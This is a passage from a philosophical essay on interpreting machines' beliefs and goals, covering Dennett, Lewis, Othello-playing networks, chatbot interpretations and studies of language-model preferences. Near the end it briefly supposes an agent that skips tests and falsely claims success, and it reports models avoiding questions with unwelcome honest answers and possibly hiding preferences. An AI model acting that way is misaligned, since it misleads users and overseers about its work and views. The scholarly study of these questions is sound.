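These tests pick only the best description they include, which can mislead. The test gave the object that moved at random a 92% chance of being a device, because the device description took 204 bits and the agent description took 208. But a plain list of its moves takes only 200 bits, so neither description captured a pattern. The test also included only the four balloons as possible goals, so the poor score of the object that turned at walls doesn't show whether it wanted to avoid walls.

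Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are subjective, because these depend on the observer's background knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can use each kind of description. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further and concludes that such measures show only how well a model fits a system. But fit isn't simply up to the observer, because once we have written down the owner's claim, it is wrong about 500 turns no matter who counts them.

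Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose testing whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having certain beliefs and acting optimally on them to reach a goal. This test doesn't compare predictions, and it depends less on the observer. But it doesn't require the interpretation to be useful, so a very simple machine might pass.

None of the tests sharply separates machines that have beliefs from machines that don't, and Dennett thought there was no sharp boundary. As we add eyes, ears and fuel bills to the thermostat, a rule for its every reaction gets longer much faster than a description of what it is trying to do, so the intentional stance gains its advantage gradually. The robot's owner is still mistaken by this standard, because the owner's description is more than 1,200 bits longer than the engineer's. But Orseau and colleagues treat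 the plain thermostat as a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, and neither predicts its behaviour clearly better than the other.

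## Whether anything decides a tie, and what follows if nothing does

Two spectators disagree about the chess program that counts pieces three moves ahead. One thinks it wants to win but judges its chances crudely, and the other thinks it wants only a lead in pieces. They expect the same move in every position, so watching more games won't settle the disagreement. The second description is a little shorter, while the first fits the programmer's purpose and also covers chess programs that work quite differently. Suppose these advantages cancel out and the two interpretations tie. The spectators can still look inside the program. If that doesn't settle the disagreement either, they have to decide what to make of the sentence "it wants to win".

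### Sentences in the head

According to Dennett, Fodor thought we should look inside the brain for what decides a tie, because he took beliefs to be sentence-like structures there. If the part of Ella's brain that holds her intentions contains a sentence about killing herself, Brown is right and Jones is wrong, even if nobody ever finds the sentence. On this view, every tie is a case of underdetermination rather than indeterminacy.

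The inner workings of some machines seem to settle which interpretation is correct. The device with twelve buttons either tests for numbers above 4 and gets 6 wrong or tests for numbers above 6 and gets 5 wrong. If its two interpreters opened it and found a circuit that compares each number with 4, and a broken wire behind button 6, nearly everyone would say that the lamp ought to light for 6. Dennett's view that such questions have no answer is hard to maintain about this device.

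But suppose they find twelve buttons with seven separate wires running to the lamp, and nothing that compares numbers. They now know how the device works but still can't say which button is faulty. Dennett replies to Fodor that minds may be more like this. His second set of frames looked like bar code although he had not started from a clean bar code, so a visible pattern needn't be produced by an equally neat process.

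If no rule inside produces the order, something else must, and Dennett suggests that it is selection. Evolution and learning keep what works, so a creature can come to behave as if it were following a wise rule, even though it contains no statement of that rule. A bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics in the same way. Dennett claims only that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, not that this proves Fodor wrong.

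Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland also suggest that beliefs seem clear-cut because words are separate items, and anyone who puts a state of mind into words has to choose one sentence or another. Churchland compares a spoken statement to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid. The definiteness of "Ella intends to do it" may therefore come from the sentence rather than from her state of mind.

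Dennett agrees that anyone who could observe her brain carrying out the decision, in the few hundred milliseconds before she acts, would side with Brown. He also allows that someone who had examined her closely enough beforehand might have predicted the decision. But he thinks that such an examiner would have dropped from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance, and Brown and Jones had both agreed to treat details of that kind as noise. Other failed predictions, including Brown's mistake about the steak, were probably also preceded by warning signs in the last moments.

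This is a good reply to the claim that Brown's interpretation is better overall, but it is less convincing about the intention itself. The evidence needn't come from neurons. If Ella writes farewell letters, Jones can notice them and change his mind without leaving the intentional stance. The letters settle what she intends that day, and the two men then disagree only about whether she already intended it a month earlier. Perhaps that question has no answer.

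### Working out a mind from all the facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his whole history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. This person must work out from these facts alone what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts fix the mental ones, not how anyone could do this in practice. He assumed that nothing else could fix them. On this assumption, two physically identical men could not differ in what they wanted, and if the physical facts leave a question about Karl's desires open, it has no answer.

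Lewis listed six principles for interpreting a person, whom he called Karl, and two of them apply even to a machine that doesn't talk. Under the Principle of Charity, we should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his evidence and his upbringing, which may explain an unusual desire such as a taste for raw eel. Under the Rationalization Principle, we should choose beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for his bodily movements.

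Lewis let the solver look inside Karl, but not for Fodor's sentences. Elliott (2023) explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis thought such inner representations plausible but not part of what we mean by belief. For Lewis, what matters is which inner states cause which others, and what behaviour they lead to. We then label the states with contents, much as we label temperatures with numbers.

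In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added evidence from outside Karl. He described a state of the Texas Instruments 58C calculator that counts as having a certain ten-digit number in register 17 because of what the state does in calculators of that model. The state may do something different in a calculator with a factory defect, but Lewis thought we should still say that this calculator has the number in register 17. Similarly, because of what one of Karl's inner states does in other people, he may have a desire that we would not attribute to him if we considered him alone.

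Comparing a program with other copies helps us interpret the chess program that always loses because of a misplaced minus sign. If ten thousand other copies lack the fault and play to win, the faulty copy also wants to win but chooses badly. But if the company sold ten thousand copies with the fault, we could compare a copy either with those or with the version the company meant to sell. Lewis accepted that it may be unclear which group is right, and that Karl's attitudes may then be indeterminate.

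Lewis also accepted a more common kind of indeterminacy. Often no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, and several compromises may be equally good. He gave the example of a compulsive thief with confused desires. The piece-counting chess program is another example. Charity supports attributing to it a desire to win, since that is what a chess program ought to want, while the Rationalization Principle supports attributing a desire for a lead in pieces, since that makes every move reasonable.

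Lewis denied only that two *perfect* solutions could conflict. He called this denial a credo. It is very hard to test, because any apparent counterexample can be taken to show that some principle was missing. It also applies to few real cases, since people and machines seldom fit any interpretation perfectly.

Nobody could carry out Lewis's task for a human being. Chalmers thinks it is closer to practical for AI systems, because researchers can know nearly everything about the algorithm a system runs and can check what it would do in other conditions. He proposes working out the system's attitudes from these computational facts.

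Two kinds of principle would guide the solver. An information principle holds that an inner state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so some cells in the visual system represent edges because they respond to them. A use principle looks at what the state leads to. On one such principle, a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers notes that information principles work well for perception, and that use principles leave many questions open. This makes goals hard to identify, because a goal needn't correlate with anything in the surroundings. For example, a chess program can have the goal of winning while it is losing.

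### A game board inside a network

Experiments on the board game Othello show how much inner evidence can achieve. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each flips any opposing discs that they trap in a line between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million lists of moves from games played with legal but otherwise random moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, the move to which it gave the highest probability was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

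This behaviour fits at least two descriptions. The network may have learned which moves tend to follow which, or it may keep track of the board. It hadn't simply memorised whole games. Li and colleagues trained another copy after leaving out all the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts the board from the first network's internal activity. Their best probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, while similar probes on an untrained network got about a quarter wrong. High accuracy doesn't show that the network itself uses the board, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a probe as flexible as this one might have computed the board itself.

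So Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and the network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the same result with a much simpler edit. Compared with the moves that were legal on the altered board, the network wrongly included or left out an average of 2.7 moves per position without the edit and 0.1 with it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported that seven different language models learned the layout of the board, so the finding isn't peculiar to one network.

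These edits help us choose between attributions of something like a belief, whereas the chess spectators had no way to choose between attributions of a goal. The researchers changed only what the network represented about the board and observed the result. If the network had only learned which moves tend to follow which, we would have no reason to expect this result. The evidence therefore favors one description for more than convenience, because it shows that the network would behave differently in a situation that no ordinary game could produce.

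Evidence from inside the network can help even when two descriptions always predict the same moves. Li and colleagues asked whether each square was black, white or empty, and a *linear* probe, which only takes weighted sums of the network's activity, did badly. Nanda and colleagues asked whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held one of the opponent's. A linear probe then got up to 99.6% of the squares right, compared with 75% for black and white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other, like converting between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The two descriptions contain the same information, but the second is closer to how the network stores it.

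The example also shows a weakness of inner evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that what probing finds depends on which concepts researchers look for. If nobody had thought of "mine" and "yours", the linear probes would have suggested that the network had no simple representation of the board.

The claim that the network works out the board and then the moves is also an idealisation, and it has exceptions just as "it wants to win" does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual version, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, halfway through the game, the network often has the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes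 readable, so it can hardly be working those moves out from the finished board. Yet when they edited the board late in the game, the predicted moves still changed to match, with about 0.11 mistakes on average. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding moves.

None of this shows what the network wants. Someone might say that it wants to make legal moves, or that it wants to predict what the players in the lists will do next. Either way, it needs to keep track of the board, and editing its representation of the board should change its moves in the same way. Researchers could train a probe for the board because they already knew where every disc was. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

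The experiments don't fully settle what the network believes, either. Friedman and Duede contrast belief with *acceptance*, which means treating something as true in order to act on it, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept during a trial that a client is innocent and privately doubt it. Acceptances guide action as beliefs do, so a probe might find the same thing in both cases. Belief should follow the evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake, so we have to vary both the evidence and the stakes to tell them apart.

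Friedman and Duede take a similar lesson from research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Biologists had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They found only by watching the fish hunt that such signals are mainly communication, and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. There can also be a gap in the other direction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a language model could have inner states that represent the world and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs and desires.

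Looking inside a system therefore settles some ties but not all. The piece-counting chess program is the clearest example of a tie that remains, because both spectators can read every line of its code without changing their minds. If the code also adjusted the value of each piece after every defeat so as to win more often, the first spectator would have a strong case, since the program would be treating the piece count as a means to winning. But the code makes no such adjustment. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* likewise allows that many similar sets of beliefs may give identical predictions, perhaps with no "ground truth" about which of them a system has.

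### Four verdicts on "it wants to win"

The two spectators do agree that the program wants a lead in pieces, although one thinks it wants this as a way of winning and the other thinks it wants this for its own sake. Only one of them thinks it wants to win. Neither thinks it hopes to humiliate its opponent. There are four main ways to treat these claims:

| Treatment | "It wants a lead in pieces" | "It wants to win" | "It hopes to humiliate its opponent" |
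|---|---|---|---|
| Only what every best interpretation includes is true | True | Neither true nor false | False |
| Claims are true relative to an interpretation | True on both | True on one, false on the other | False on both |
| Both patterns are real | Part of both patterns | Part of one pattern | Part of neither |
| Wants are a useful fiction | Fits the fiction | Fits one version of the fiction | Doesn't fit |

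Lewis proposed the first treatment as one of two natural ways to talk about Karl when the best interpretations conflict. Davidson's view is much the same, since he took the facts to be whatever stays the same across all good interpretations. On this treatment, it isn't true that the program has no wish to win, because one of the best interpretations includes that wish. It is true that the program either wants to win or wants a lead in pieces for its own sake, though neither claim is true by itself.

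The treatment becomes stranger as more interpretations tie. Suppose twenty interpretations of Ella tie, and each leaves out a different one of the same twenty beliefs. It is then not true of any particular belief that she has it, because one of the interpretations leaves it out. But it is true that she has nineteen of the twenty, since every interpretation gives her nineteen. This is consistent, but it's an odd thing to say about a person.

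On the relative treatment, "it wants to win" is incomplete in the way that "it is 32 degrees" is incomplete until we name a scale. Armstrong's view that preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose is close to this. An advantage of the relative treatment is that the two spectators don't contradict each other. But if any interpretation would do, the robot vacuum cleaner's owner could say that, relative to her own interpretation, it wants to avoid the cat, and nobody could ever attribute too much. So the treatment has to be limited to interpretations that tie for best, and its defenders still need an objective standard for which ones do.

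Dennett preferred to say that there can be two "equally real" patterns in the same behaviour. This isn't contradictory, since a person can successfully bet on either one. It is harder to move from these patterns to a conclusion about what the system wants. For an interpretationist, a system has the attitudes that the best interpretation assigns, so if two interpretations tie for best, perhaps it has the attitudes from both. Lewis called this the "more daring" way of talking about Karl, and compared the problem with stories that contradict themselves.

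Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. We can say only that Watson was wounded, or we can say that he was wounded in both places, though neither story describes a man with both wounds. Similarly, neither spectator described a program that wants to win and also wants *only* a lead in pieces, and that combination is inconsistent. Dennett avoided this result by concluding only that no deeper fact makes one pattern, and not the other, a description of the individual's real beliefs.

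The fourth treatment drops the claim that the program literally wants anything. Peter Smith took this view of centres of gravity, but he noticed that Dennett wouldn't say the same about beliefs, because Dennett thought they belong to a real pattern.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends the related view that the words chatbots produce are literally meaningless, but that we treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe from which we learn about the real world. He compares this to describing Italy as a boot. Somebody who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the boot doesn't believe Italy is a boot, but the listener still learns where Crotone is. Mallory also discusses Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who in the 1960s asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, his simple imitation of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum thought such people were deluded.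 Mallory thinks it's more likely that she was imagining a conversation than that she believed the program was intelligent.

Mallory's argument is about the meaning of what chatbots write, and he treats whether a network has states that represent things as a separate question. But the boot example shows how a fictionalist about wants could still say that some attributions are mistaken. Someone who says that Crotone is on the heel has made a mistake about Italy, even though Italy has no heel. Likewise, it is a mistake to say that the chess program hopes to humiliate its opponent if nothing about the program makes that the right thing to imagine. On this view, a tie is a case where the same program fits two games of make-believe equally well.

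Dennett has a reason to resist calling beliefs a fiction. He observed that a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window would draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and that changing its typeface would matter less than changing its meaning. We can predict these differences by asking what passers-by will come to believe. So beliefs seem to make a difference in the world, while the boot we see in the shape of Italy doesn't. A fictionalist could reply that the state of people's brains draws the crowd, and that "belief" is just a handy way to sort brains into groups. The two sides would then agree about how large the crowd would be, but disagree about whether such a grouping counts as real.

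### Whose choice, and useful to whom

If two interpretations tie, Dennett wrote, the choice of a pattern is "up to the observer", who can decide on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds". The observer decides which description to use, but not what the machine wants or whether the descriptions tie. If Brown and Jones have each won seven of their fourteen disagreements, they are tied whatever anyone prefers. Similarly, the robot's owner can't make her claim about the cat as good as the engineer's by choosing it. Choosing a description doesn't make it true either, so a spectator who chooses "it wants to win" doesn't give the program a new goal.

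Whether two descriptions are equally good overall depends on how much we care about accuracy, brevity and speed. When the two men bet on dots, Jones earned more because Brown needed three times as long to work out each bet. Brown would have earned more if he had needed only twice as long, and they would have tied if he had needed about 2.6 times as long. So whether two descriptions tie is objective once we fix the purpose and the user's abilities, but they may tie for one person and not for another.

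Dennett thought that individuals seldom choose these standards, because evolution builds them into our senses and our culture. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater treats a patch of ground full of ants as a single source of food. The anteater isn't mistaken about how many ants there are, since it has no use for the number.

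People dealing with the piece-counting program have different purposes too. A beginner who wants an enjoyable game can think of it as trying to win. Someone who wants to beat it may do better to think of it as collecting pieces. Both descriptions imply that it will take a queen offered as bait, but the second makes it easier to think of offering one while preparing a slow attack.

Some kinds of usefulness shouldn't count, though. A company might profit from telling customers that its chess program loves playing with them. This profit comes from selling the description, as the astrologer's does, and the company could make it even if the program moved at random. Dennett's test was whether someone can profit by *betting* on a pattern, and a claim about love that changes no prediction fails it.

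Friedman and Duede discuss a more difficult kind of usefulness, based on a view called *mindshaping*, which holds that people attribute attitudes partly to influence one another. A child who hears that she is the sort of person who wants to share may start sharing, because she has learned what others expect of such a person. An attribution that was inaccurate at first may therefore become accurate. If two interpretations of the child tied, choosing one would help to break the tie. This works only on something that responds to what people say about it, and the piece-counting program doesn't.

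### Claiming too much definiteness

If the first spectator insists that the program *definitely* wants to win, that seems to be a mistake, even though no rival has shown that it wants something else. Lewis held that where the best interpretations conflict, a person's attitudes are indeterminate. He didn't discuss people who state a contested attitude as definite, but one can infer from his view that if it is indeterminate whether the program wants to win, then it is false that it definitely does. Calling a paint halfway between blue and green "definitely blue" is wrong in the same way. The second spectator would make the opposite mistake by insisting that the program definitely has no wish to win.

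The inference doesn't depend entirely on Lewis's cautious treatment. On the relative treatment, nothing is true of the program's wants independently of an interpretation, so an unqualified "definitely" is too strong. If both patterns are real, neither is the one correct account of its wants. A fictionalist will also reject the first spectator's claim, at least if the spectator means it literally. The exception is Lewis's more daring proposal, on which the program has every attitude that any of the best interpretations assigns. In that case it does want to win, and the first spectator is right.

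Fictionalists and Lewis disagree about the denial. If programs literally want nothing, then it is literally true that this one definitely has no wish to win. But the reason it is true is unrelated to the tie, and it would be just as true of a program that played brilliantly. The proposal that both the assertion and the denial are errors therefore assumes that programs can have wants.

But people don't usually add "definitely". A spectator who says the program wants to win may only mean that assuming so is a good way to predict its moves, which is true. The remark misleads when a listener infers something from it that the tied interpretations don't share. For example, the listener may expect the program to give up its queen for a checkmate six moves away, which it won't do. It would be safer to say that the program tries to get ahead in pieces, perhaps as a way of winning, since both interpretations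 support that.

Even if several interpretations of everyone tie, we are probably not mistaken when we say that a friend definitely wants to come to a party, because tied interpretations agree about most things, and her wish to come is likely one of them. The mistake of treating something as definite when the interpretations disagree should mostly concern finer distinctions, such as whether she wants to come for the company or to avoid seeming rude. Dennett and Churchland's point about words is useful here, because our sentences may force us to choose between motives that she never separated.

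A claim of indeterminacy can also be overconfident. Before anyone opened the device with twelve buttons, a person who said that neither 5 nor 6 was really the faulty button would have been guessing. If the device turned out to contain a circuit that compares each number with 4, that person would have been wrong, and someone who had said "definitely 6" would have been right by luck. Someone who had said "we don't know which" would have been correct whatever was inside.

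## Language models: which interpretations are real rivals

Two interpretations seem plausible for the piece-counting program, which can only make chess moves. A chatbot can write about anything, and its answers can be interpreted in at least five ways. Frankish discusses a conversation he had with ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. He asked about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac, and it told him that Balzac had married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine, in 1850.

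Frankish then asked ChatGPT about Balzac's wedding in other ways. It replied that Balzac was not in Rome that day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. It also said that Sally, an imaginary admirer of Balzac who wants to see the town where he was married, should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these replies only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married there. The pattern is noisy, since on another trial ChatGPT said Paris.

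It is harder to say what the model wanted when it answered:

| Interpretation | What the model wants | What it believes |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The user to know where Balzac was married | Balzac was married in Berdychiv |
| Chat game | To make a good move in a game of conversation | Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and saying so is a good move |
| Next word | To predict the next word | Certain words usually follow certain others |
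| Sentence beliefs | Usually, to play the chat game | The sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good one to use |
| Character | To play a helpful assistant | Whatever the part requires |

### Why Frankish prefers a game

Frankish thinks the first interpretation is wrong. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. People need one another's cooperation, so they have reasons to inform, warn and advise. A language model doesn't have to keep itself alive or reproduce, and it doesn't change in response to its conversations. It replies like a cooperative partner because its makers trained it on text that people wrote for such purposes.

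But beliefs alone don't make anyone act, so an interpreter still has to find a desire behind the answer. Frankish finds it by comparing the model with a chess computer. The computer doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time, so the simplest description is that it wants to play chess. Similarly, he says, the model wants to play the *chat game*, in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that counts as cooperative in human conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice summed up cooperation in four maxims, by which speakers should be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. Frankish concludes that the model has a great many beliefs and only one goal.

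Interpreting the model as only playing a game is less of a simplification than it seems. To play well, the model has to work out what would be a true, relevant and sufficiently informative answer to this user, just as it would if it wanted to inform them. So the argument depends mostly on needs. Yet Frankish accepts that the chess computer wants to play chess, although it doesn't need to. Dennett's rule for attributing desires also mentions a system's purpose, and informing people is part of a chatbot's purpose. Frankish calls his denial a default position that strong arguments could overturn, which seems about right.

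Frankish rejects the next-word interpretation as unhelpful, not as false. To predict the Balzac replies with it, we would have to attribute to the model detailed beliefs about which words follow which in that exact context. This would be at least as hard as working through the model's design, so in effect we would be taking the design stance. We can go further than Frankish, because the interpretation also gives wrong predictions if it is a claim about the model's goal. After learning to predict text, chatbots go through a second stage of training, in which feedback from human testers shapes their replies. On a web page, a question about Balzac's wedding might be followed by nine more quiz questions. A system that only wanted to predict text would often write those questions, whereas ChatGPT answers the first one.

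Frankish took the example about beliefs and sentences from Dennett, who took it from Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*. In the play, a character reads aloud from a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would have bet on it in a quiz. He called this attitude to a sentence an *opinion*, which he thought very different from ordinary belief. Perhaps the model has only opinions. It would then believe that this sentence helps to produce truthful replies, but not that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

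Frankish suspects that both descriptions would predict the same replies and are therefore "merely notational variants of each other", which would make them like Davidson's two temperature scales. We can convert any belief about the world into a belief that the matching sentence is fit to use. The sentence version is clumsier, because a model that answers the same question in French needs a belief about another sentence for the same fact. The two versions predict different behavior only if the system does something besides write. For example, a person who believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv and wants to see the place buys a ticket there, which a belief about the sentence alone would not predict.

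### Playing a part

Shanahan (2025) says language models can adopt an endless variety of personas, given suitable prompts. This suggests that the helpful assistant is only one of the parts a model can play. The assistant believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv and wants to tell us, while the model merely produces what the assistant would say. This distinction also makes it hard to call a model's false answer a lie.

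Whether the assistant itself can believe anything is disputed. According to Keeling and Street (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks such characters exist only in the user's mind, because several copies of a model may take turns producing one conversation, so no single thing underlies the character. Keeling and Street argue against him. If they are right, "it wants to inform the user" may be true of the assistant but false of the model.

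The wish to inform also needs widening before we compare it with the others. If we ask ChatGPT for a story in which Balzac gets married in Rome, it will write one. So its standing wish can only be to help the user, which in Frankish's conversation meant informing him. The five interpretations form ten pairs, and these are the verdicts for GPT-3.5, which could only write:

| Pairs | Verdict | What could change it |
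|---|---|---|
| Next word against each of the other four | Next word refuted as a goal | Nothing, unless the replies change |
| Sentence beliefs against helping, the game and the character | Rewording | Actions other than writing |
| Helping against the game and the character | Tie, though Frankish thinks helping refuted | Actions other than writing, or instructions that put an end to the helping |
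| The game against the character | Tie | Stable traits that the rules don't mention |

The last tie resembles the one between Brown and Jones. Frankish lets instructions change the rules, so both interpretations can explain why the model will play a pirate when asked. But they divide its behaviour differently into pattern and noise. If a chatbot regularly avoided putting lists in alphabetical order, the game's rules would not explain this, so on the game interpretation we would have to call it noise. Someone who thinks the model is playing a character could count it as part of the character.

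### Marion Starlight

All five interpretations attribute some beliefs and desires to the model, but another view attributes none. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call their version of this view *bibliotechnism* and begin by defending it. A photocopied page can refer to Shakespeare because the author of the original did. On this view, a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning in a similar way, because the model takes its words from human text and reliably combines them as people do, into sentences someone could understand.

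They then describe a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person and state true facts about them under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training text had used it for him. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, so even the things it names are new.

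On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might supply the intention, and argue that none will do:

- The testers who gave the model feedback can't be essential, because a model without such feedback could probably do the task.
- Its makers' intentions vary. One team might build the same model to chat and another to measure how probable sentences are.
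- The user might not exist. A program that generates random prompts could produce the request by luck.
- Readers can find meaning in marks that the wind makes in sand, so their understanding isn't enough.

The problem disappears if the model itself has the intention, so Lederman and Mahowald count the invented names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

We could also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, a reply they have some sympathy with. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that models can't plausibly have them. Both sides agree that meaning depends on intention. For an interpretationist, the question is whether attributing the intention helps with prediction, and it seems to. If we ask GPT-4 who Marion Starlight's allies were, we should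 expect it to name Robespierre's.

This is a good argument against the library, but it doesn't help us choose among the other interpretations. Someone playing a guessing game also intends a code name to stand for a particular person, and needn't care whether anyone learns history. Lederman and Mahowald even allow that the model may intend the name to refer to whatever "Robespierre" refers to, which fits the sentence version.

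### When the system can act

Frankish asks why we shouldn't say that people are only playing the chat game too. He concedes that if we had only their words, this might predict them just as well. But people also act, and their actions are systematically related to their words, so we need to attribute many more desires to make sense of both. In the chat game as he defines it, players don't respond to what they perceive outside the text, and their moves don't lead to actions outside it, such as fetching an object.

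Many newer systems aren't limited in this way. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, for instance, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave models "free time" on a computer where they could run commands and search the web. Suppose a user asks such a system to repair a faulty program. It runs the program's tests, sees that three fail, edits a file and runs them again. When one still fails, it tries something else, and it reports back only when they all pass. If it wanted only to write a reply that sounded cooperative, it could have claimed success at once, whereas the interpretation that it wants the program to work predicts all the extra steps.

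Another system might skip the tests and claim success anyway, which would support Frankish. We therefore have to examine each system. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested didn't fully use their abilities to pursue the goals they were given, so attributions of such goals will have exceptions.

Frankish could enlarge the game so that running commands counts as a move. The system would then have one goal, to do what a good assistant would do, and we would expect it to repair the program. But we could also say that a human mechanic only wants to play the mechanic game, and Frankish doesn't say that. He could reply that mechanics have needs and the system has none, but that can't be decisive if a chess computer without needs can want to play chess. So his view is defensible for GPT-3.5, but it doesn't describe a system that keeps working until the program runs very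 well.

The sentence version is also a worse interpretation of agents. An agent that believes a file is in a certain folder will open that folder. If it believes only that the sentence "the file is in that folder" is a good one to use, we have to add that it acts as though such sentences were true, which is hardly different from believing them.

### Do models have stable preferences?

Someone could accept all this and still say that these systems want only what users ask them to want. A system like that shouldn't care which of two tasks it gets. Researchers have tested whether models care, and their results conflict.

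Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers showed each pair in both orders. If a model prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it should also prefer *x* to *z*. Random choices would break this rule in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models broke it less than 1% of the time. The preferences also carried over to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. In more than 60% of cases, the largest models named the outcome that their earlier choices ranked highest.

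Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems, some of them alarming. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o on every pairing of 11 of these countries. When each of the four possible answers favoured one side or the other, it again valued some countries' people more than others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that every time. This counts heavily against attributing a ten-to-one preference to GPT-4o, since an agent that cared so much would hardly say it had no preference every time it could. A better interpretation is that GPT-4o treats the lives as equal and leans one way when forced to choose. It might instead be hiding its preference, but then we would need to find some other behaviour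 that shows it.

"No preference" can mean that an agent is indifferent or that it has no settled view. *Mind the Gap* (2026) separates these by offering models both "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide".

Khan and colleagues also found that, in a survey of opinions from 15 countries, listing the same answers in the opposite order often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of a model's choices, but the differences between models that it examined remained after translation.

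Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion with some of the same outcomes. If a model chooses an outcome over some alternative, it should still do so when the outcome has more of whatever makes it attractive. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. That makes 3,000 series of seven results for each model. A series passed if the model never chose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

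| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

So the largest model wasn't the most consistent, and time to reason helped more than size did. A series fails the test if it drops at any point, even from 50% to 48%. But a model that always rejected the outcome, however attractive, would still pass, with seven results of 0%. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measured whether the results tended to rise.

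The studies conflict less than they seem to. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability affects the model's choices only when it is close to indifferent. An interpreter can therefore say that a model prefers one thing to another when the two are far apart in its ranking, but should say nothing definite when they are close. This also explains how a model can almost never choose in circles and yet fail many of the seven-step tests.

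All these choices were hypothetical. Wang and colleagues had 20 models carry out whichever tasks the models chose. In one experiment, each model chose between two questions 900 times, answering the one it picked each time. Models nearly always avoided product recommendations and ethical judgements, and favoured explaining concepts. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types of question was usually large enough for it to choose the favourite 97% of the time. The models also avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, they would choose an ordinary question over one of these about 86% of the time.

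Some of this fits Frankish's game. A player who wants to make cooperative moves might well prefer questions that allow a very helpful answer, and the models did. Frankish could also say that testers' feedback taught the models to avoid harmful or obscene questions. It is harder to explain why, among professional tasks, the models preferred scientific and technical work to property and retail.

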